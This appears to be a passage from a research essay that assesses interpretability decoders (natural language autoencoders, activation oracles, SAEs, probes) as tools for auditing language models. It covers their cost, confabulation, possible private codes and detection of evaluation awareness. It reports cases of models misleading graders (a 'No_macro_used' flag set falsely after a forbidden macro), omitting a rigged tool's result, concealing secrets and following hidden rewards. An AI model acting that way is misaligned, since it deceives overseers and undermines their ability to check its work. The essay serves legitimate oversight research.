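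Researchers can score this test only when they can run the edit themselves, and then they don't need a tool. Auditors use interpretability on questions they can't settle that way, such as whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. In a post on Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may be better at detecting such beliefs, but say that claims about beliefs often imply claims about causes. If an auditor reports that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission system, this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the system without that belief. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence.

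The SAE was no more help than the decoders, so the study doesn't favour hand-built tools. A different learned method showed promise. The researchers used tens of thousands of automatically generated claims to train two Qwen models to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. A model trained on the same data about another model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did, which suggests that self-knowledge played no part. This training uses no activations and fits Sutton's description of a general method at least as well as a decoder does.

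### What a reading costs

An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation, while a probe or an SAE needs one matrix multiplication. We can compare the compute they need for a transcript of 10,000 tokens, assuming that the target model and the NLA's verbalizer have eight billion parameters each, each activation has 4,096 numbers, and the SAE has 65,536 features. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

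| Task | Operations per token of transcript | Operations for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a probe | 2 × 4,096 | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Find the active SAE features | 2 × 4,096 × 65,536 | 5 × 10¹² |
| Run the target model | 2 × 8 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Describe every activation with an NLA | 500 × 2 × 8 billion | 8 × 10¹⁶ |

The NLA takes about 500 times as much computation as running the target model on the transcript, and about 15,000 times as much as the SAE. It also produces five million tokens of text for a single layer, which would cost $125 at $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus in the prompt-edit study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run NLAs on every token of transcripts longer than about this one, or on every token that a model produces during reinforcement learning. Probes and SAEs might take little enough computation for that.

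Each SAE feature also needs a description, but it only has to be written once. Automatic descriptions cost about 2 cents each in the oracle study, which would come to around $1,300 for this dictionary. The cost of an activation oracle falls in between, since it can take several activations at once and give a short answer, but every new question requires another run.

Auditors can reduce the cost of an NLA by reading fewer activations. Reading 50 randomly chosen tokens in the example above would cost about 60 cents, but a sample that small can miss something brief. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The suspicion appeared less often in the 50 descriptions than in the text itself, because the remark took up a small part of a long response.

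Another option is to average activations over windows of tokens before describing them. With 64-token windows, this would take 157 descriptions and cost about $2. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging works for some kinds of information and not others. Their NLAs revealed a Taboo model's word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows diluted it and gave worse results. In another test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen invented the missing fact. Signs of the invention appeared throughout the invented passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond it.

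Running an experiment sometimes costs less than reading activations with a decoder. In the prompt-edit study, a full investigation, including edits, resampling and checks, cost about $1.90, not counting the computation to run the target model. An auditor could directly test a dozen possible causes for a fraction of the cost of having a decoder describe every token.

#### Whether anyone has matched the computation

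None of these comparisons gave each method the same amount of computation. In the Haiku 3.5 game, the NLA and the SAE both used generic data, but the NLA took far more computation to run. The prompt-edit study limited the number of calls, but one NLA call could produce 32 long descriptions, while one SAE call returned 32 short lists of features. The Activation Difference Lens needs tuning but no training, whereas an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 10 hours to train on an H100 chip.

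This could change how we interpret the Haiku 3.5 result. Suppose that agents without an NLA win 3% of the time, the upper limit of what Anthropic reports. If their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

which is about as good as a single attempt with an NLA. If the true rate is 1%, it would take 15 attempts. Repeated attempts by the same agent probably wouldn't be independent, and the auditor would have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. Still, it would be useful to know whether the computation that goes into an NLA would find more hidden motives if agents spent it on longer conversations.

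For Sutton's argument to apply to decoders, they must turn extra computation into better audits more effectively than other methods can. They don't have to win on equal computation, since AlphaZero used far more than Stockfish during training and its victory still counts as an example of the lesson. The prompt-edit study is a small test of whether extra computation helps, because it varied the number of calls from two to ten. The NLA's AUROC stayed 0.006 to 0.012 below the transcript-only score throughout, and the SAE and the oracle didn't improve with more calls either.

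### Using the tools together

Some methods need far more resources per reading than others, so an auditor could run a probe or an SAE over every token, use an NLA where something looks odd, and save experiments or circuit analysis for the claims that matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest the second half of this workflow, using NLAs to generate hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to check them.

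Their example is the arithmetic problem in which Claude Opus 4.6 did not report the rigged tool's wrong result. The system prompt said that users could not see the tool's output, so Claude might have been deliberately deceiving the user about it. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, which the researchers took to mean that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. The attribution graph then largely supported the NLA's main suggestion, that Claude had relied on an answer it had already worked out.

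The NLA may not have been necessary for the first step, suggesting a cause. In the prompt-edit study, Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning its cause. In all ten attempts, both models' first guess was that Claude had computed the answer itself. The researchers did the same for three other cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, including the replies in Russian that came from badly translated training data. For every case, each model included the right cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, once someone has noticed a behaviour, it seems easy to list plausible causes and harder to tell which one is right.

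An NLA is more useful when nobody has noticed anything unusual yet, because an auditor can scan its descriptions for concepts that don't belong in the conversation. But at 500 tokens per activation, this use also takes the most compute.

For the rigged tool, an auditor could supplement the attribution graph with a simple experiment, replacing the problem with one that Claude can't solve without the tool. If Claude ignored the tool because it already had an answer, it should now report whatever number the tool returns.

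## Whether training rewards true descriptions

The claim about the rigged tool is unusually easy to test, because an auditor can change the problem and run Claude again. Most claims that auditors care about, such as whether a model meant to deceive anyone, can't be tested this way and have no label to check them against. In Go the training score was also the goal, but a decoder's score is only a proxy for what its users want, which is a true account of the target model's state. If a decoder can score well without giving a true account, more training may raise its score without making its account any truer.

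Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, sorts claims by what would settle them. For the rigged tool, the sorting looks like this:

| Claim | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The user asked an arithmetic question | The transcript |
| The activation represents the number 491 | The activation |
| Claude relied on its own answer, not the tool's | The whole computation that led to the reply |

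If an auditor already has the transcript, reading activations can help only with claims that the transcript doesn't settle. Researchers can seldom label those claims as true or false, so most tests of decoders use claims about the text.

### Recovering the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a decoder's success text inversion could explain. In the paper's tasks, the target model reads a text that mentions something, such as the United States, and the decoder has to supply a related fact, such as its currency. Across six tasks, a decoder made from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the LatentQA questions was right 64% of the time, as was an ordinary copy of Llama that received the text and no activations. With Ministral 8B, a copy given only the text was right 68% of the time, and the decoder 61%.

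Li and colleagues then trained another model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text. They gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64%. The Llama did worse than the decoder on two tasks about athletes and better on one about food. A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence that the decoder does more than reconstruct the text, though the result doesn't prove that it was doing so.

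A stricter test keeps the text the same and changes the model's state. Researchers working under Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan built one for the activation oracle for Qwen3-32B. They wrote 25 pairs of problems in which one version was complete and the other lacked a fact needed to solve it. One problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while its partner gave only the area. From Qwen's reasoning they collected 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could come from either version. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer whether or not the problem was complete. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete. The result would be the same if Qwen's activations on those phrases contained no information about the missing fact, which a probe trained on the same activations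 could have tested.

The researchers compared the oracle with a probe on sycophancy, using dilemmas on which Qwen reliably switched its answer to match the user's stated preference. They took ten responses where the user had stated a preference and ten where the user had not, and asked the oracle whether the user had influenced the answer. The oracle's AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the probe and 0.5 for guessing. But the sample was very small, and they scored the probe on its own training data, which probably inflated its result.

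Another experiment edited Qwen's earlier reasoning so that Qwen would reconsider for a different reason, but left the tokens that the oracle read unchanged. Across 15 edits, the oracle's answer changed correctly only when it repeated a keyword from immediately before those tokens. For example, when Qwen switched from checking an algebraic identity to checking the last digit, the oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the tokens it read.

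NLAs are less able to copy a whole text into the description, because many of the training texts are longer than a description can be, but they can still summarise it. Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin, who concluded that much of the open NLAs' reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt.

### Drawing on the decoder's own knowledge

Suppose a text mentions Alice, and an auditor asks what the target model has learned about her home country. A decoder that recovers her name can answer from what it has learned about Alice, even if the target model has learned nothing about her. Li and colleagues found that decoders tended to do this when they had knowledge that the target model lacked.

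The problem is hard to detect when the decoder began as a copy of the target model, because the two models' weights contain nearly the same information. For example, Qwen's weights contain facts about subjects censored in China that it will not state. The researchers under Nanda and Rajamanoharan asked its oracle what the model was hiding about Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle's answers included censored facts, but they sometimes included more when the researchers gave it no activations at all. Oracle training had apparently undone some of Qwen's censorship, so the oracle could state the facts from its own weights. Running a decoder without activations is an easy control, and any answer it still gives is poor evidence about the target model.

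A decoder can also guess when the activations contain the information but it fails to read it. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, the same oracle repeatedly answered 10 and 12, although the true answers ranged from −8,369 to 138. Slava Chalnev's decoder had a similar problem. On problems with two-digit answers, it never gave the right number, and its descriptions included the correct first digit 52% of the time. A linear probe on the same activations found the first digit every time. More training might help, since the information is present, but only if the score rewards the decoder for reporting it.

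Descriptions are hardest to judge when they are also good inferences from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The activation may have represented that, but a person who read only the script would probably suspect the same thing.

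Hu and Greenblatt test whether NLA descriptions reveal how a model reached a mathematical answer without writing out any steps. They read only the final position before the answer, according to Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. Because the model writes no steps, a verbalizer can't copy the reasoning from the text. But, as in Bazzani and Mossing's MATH test, the description may give a sensible method that the model didn't use.

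### Private codes

Training could also produce a code between the two halves of an NLA, in which ordinary words carry meanings that no human reader would guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. If the exact wording had carried hidden information, translation into French should have destroyed much of it.

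Denamganaï ran a similar test on an open NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, with 60 conversations and a rewriter that was not involved in training the NLA. Damage here is the angle by which changing a description moves the reconstruction, as a percentage of the angle by which substituting a description of another conversation moves it. The median rewording did 2.1% damage, while shuffling the words did 15.2%. About one rewording in twenty did more than 25%, even though a language model judged that the meaning had not changed, and a reader could not tell from the text which rewordings would do this. Anurin found that one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written for another model, with a loss equivalent to roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Reconstructors therefore seem to use the descriptions mostly as plain English.

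These tests can catch a code that depends on particular words, but not one that depends on their meaning. If a verbalizer wrote "king" whenever the text was about a minister, a French translation would contain the same error, and the reconstructor could still learn that it stood for a minister. Something similar may have happened in the NLA that started from deliberately false summaries. That NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one.

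Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough optimisation pressure, training would probably end in a code that people can't read. They have not seen this happen since they introduced the warm start and the KL penalty, but longer training would put more pressure on both.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that plain English would not solve the problem either. A description has to identify an activation for the activation to be rebuilt from it, but it can do that without being right about what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", which identifies it, and then explains that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the verbalizer replaced that explanation with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, its reward would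 change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

Chalnev's results fit this argument. His reconstructor matched a description to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes beat his decoder at classifying the same activations. He concluded that the matching mostly confirmed that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

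Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying and describing more directly. The test uses the reconstructor R as a judge, which scores a description c of an activation h by

score(c, h) = cos(R(c), h)

The reconstruction score is 1 when the rebuilt vector points in the same direction as the activation and lower when it points elsewhere. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's description of an activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The activation's own description scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

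A language model then changed a single claim in each description and kept the rest nearly word for word. In one case, a user's question about trademark compliance became one about copyright compliance. The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The result is therefore compatible with either a modest ability to tell true from false or no ability at all.

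The geometry explains why one claim matters so little. The reconstruction already misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For small angles, an error θ and a perpendicular movement δ combine to give roughly

√(θ² + δ²) = √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

so the change adds only 0.06 degrees to the error. That is also the average increase that Denamganaï measured for the false claims. Light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. By this score, a false description in the verbalizer's usual words beats a true one in different words.

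The test favored the NLA because the reconstructor had access to the activation, which a human reader can't interpret. But it may also have put the NLA at a disadvantage. Denamganaï treated the NLA's own descriptions as true, but NLA descriptions contain many false claims, so some edits may have replaced one false claim with another. A judge can't prefer the truth when both versions are false, so including such pairs would pull the result towards 50%. The test also covered only one NLA, and only claims that a person could have checked against the transcript without any interpretability tool.

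### False claims during training

A confabulation is a fluent claim by a decoder that is false of the activation or its context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from NLA descriptions and compare them with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training, but most of the false claims were near misses. For example, given a passage from Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations.

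The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, so training should favor true claims. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, and both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score based on closeness would produce this order. Naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty still helps to locate the activation, so training rewards it to some extent. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether true claims about the model's reasoning help the reconstructor more than false ones.

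*How robust are natural language autoencoders* found a decline on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. As Denamganaï reports the results, a language model judged 21% of an ordinary NLA's claims plausible after the warm start and 7.6% at the end of training. The two studies used different models and judges, so their percentages aren't comparable, but reconstruction training didn't make the descriptions more accurate in either study. Briefly rewarding accuracy, as Bazzani and Mossing did, improved only the claims about the text.

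Anthropic's public announcement says that the method "does speak for itself", while the technical paper advises readers to look for recurring themes and distrust single details. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, which gives this advice some support. Recurrence is a weaker check on an inference that the decoder makes every time, such as that a user is Irish.

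### Evidence that decoders read more than the text

The best evidence against a purely sceptical view comes from giving identical prompts to models with different secrets. Torrielli and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four open models to conceal one of three words, "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then applied NLAs that had been made for the original models and never trained on any of the secrets. The three copies of each model read the same prompt, which contained none of the words. The descriptions of their activations on this prompt named the model's own secret 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's secret at most 2.8% of the time.

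The text and the verbalizer were the same, so the difference must have come from the activations. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can therefore explain these answers. This doesn't show that the rest of each description was true, or that NLAs would do as well with beliefs and plans. Oracles can also detect signals like this. When the researchers under Nanda and Rajamanoharan added a weak "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations, the oracle detected it before a language model reading Qwen's output detected any change.

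#### Editing a description to steer the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the steering method from the rabbit couplet to test how Claude responds to rewards. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions said that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" and added the resulting steering vector at one token of the system prompt. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit did not mention any particular answer, so it can't have worked just by making certain words more likely, which was a possible explanation when "mouse" replaced "rabbit" in the couplet. The setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce Claude's original behaviour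 through the public version of the model.

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a vector with a corresponding effect on the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true. The steering vector is computed from two descriptions alone, so editing a mistaken description could produce a similar vector. Šekrst and Geld suggest that Claude may respond to the added vector much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. If so, the steering would work whether the original activation represented a belief about the reward, a copy of the instructions or a disposition towards even numbers.

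#### Suspecting a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is the state that NLA users have studied most carefully. No one can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect it. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any description referred to a test.

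On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. In 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, only two counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure rose when the researchers steered Claude towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several differences were within the noise.

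These results show that the descriptions vary with something that differs between tests and ordinary use, often when Claude's own words contain no sign of it. Šekrst and Geld argue that this could be the artificial tone of a prompt or the format of a benchmark, and that Claude need not believe it is being tested. Text inversion could also contribute, since a verbalizer that recovers an exam question may identify it as one. The steering test is harder to explain that way, but it mainly shows that the NLA can detect a direction that researchers have added.

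The percentages themselves mean little. If one description in a thousand referred to a test by mistake, the chance of at least one such error in a transcript would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

which would be enough to mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accordingly recommend using the measure to compare conditions, and not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

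### What more computation could fix

Training might eventually reward accurate claims about an activation's contents more than it does now, if reconstruction improves enough. Suppose longer training reduced the reconstructor's error from 22 degrees to 5, and a one-word change that made a claim false still moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees at right angles to the existing error. The error would then rise to √(5² + 1.6²), or about 5.25 degrees, so the false claim would add 0.25 degrees, four times as much as before. But this would require the squared error to fall by about 95%, and each further gain in FVE takes far more training than the last. A description of a few hundred words may not even be able to carry that much information. So far, the rates of false claims provide no evidence that training is starting to reward accuracy more.

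Training an NLA for ten times as long wouldn't test its claims about why a model did something. Its descriptions would still be compared with a vector, and that comparison can't show whether an explanation of the vector's role is correct. More supervised examples can teach an oracle to answer more questions, but most of the available answers describe text or planted facts. Auditors can check a description by other means, but Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are least available for hidden beliefs and deception, the cases auditors most want the tool for.

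Changing the score is more promising than training longer on the present one. Denamganaï proposes training an NLA to distinguish a true account from false ones, with a penalty such as

max(0, γ − s_true + s_false)

Here s_true is the score of the true account, s_false is the score of the best false one, and γ is the margin by which s_true should exceed s_false. With γ = 0.10 and scores of 0.93 and 0.92, the penalty is 0.09, and it disappears only when the gap reaches 0.10. Unlike reconstruction, this penalty favors NLA descriptions that include the detail separating trademark from copyright.

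The formula needs examples of true and false accounts. A language model can produce them for claims about a text, because the transcript contains the answer. For internal states, Denamganaï suggests causing the state so that researchers know what it is. They could steer a model towards one of two personas while it reads the same transcript, then ask the decoder which persona was present. Someone with only the transcript could do no better than guess, so a decoder that beat chance would have to be reading the activations.

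A program could generate any number of examples like these, so more computation would allow more training on something closer to what auditors want. But the labels would still describe states that researchers had induced. Steered activations can differ from those a model produces by itself, and a decoder might learn to recognise traces of steering without getting better at reading a suspicion or a plan that arose naturally.
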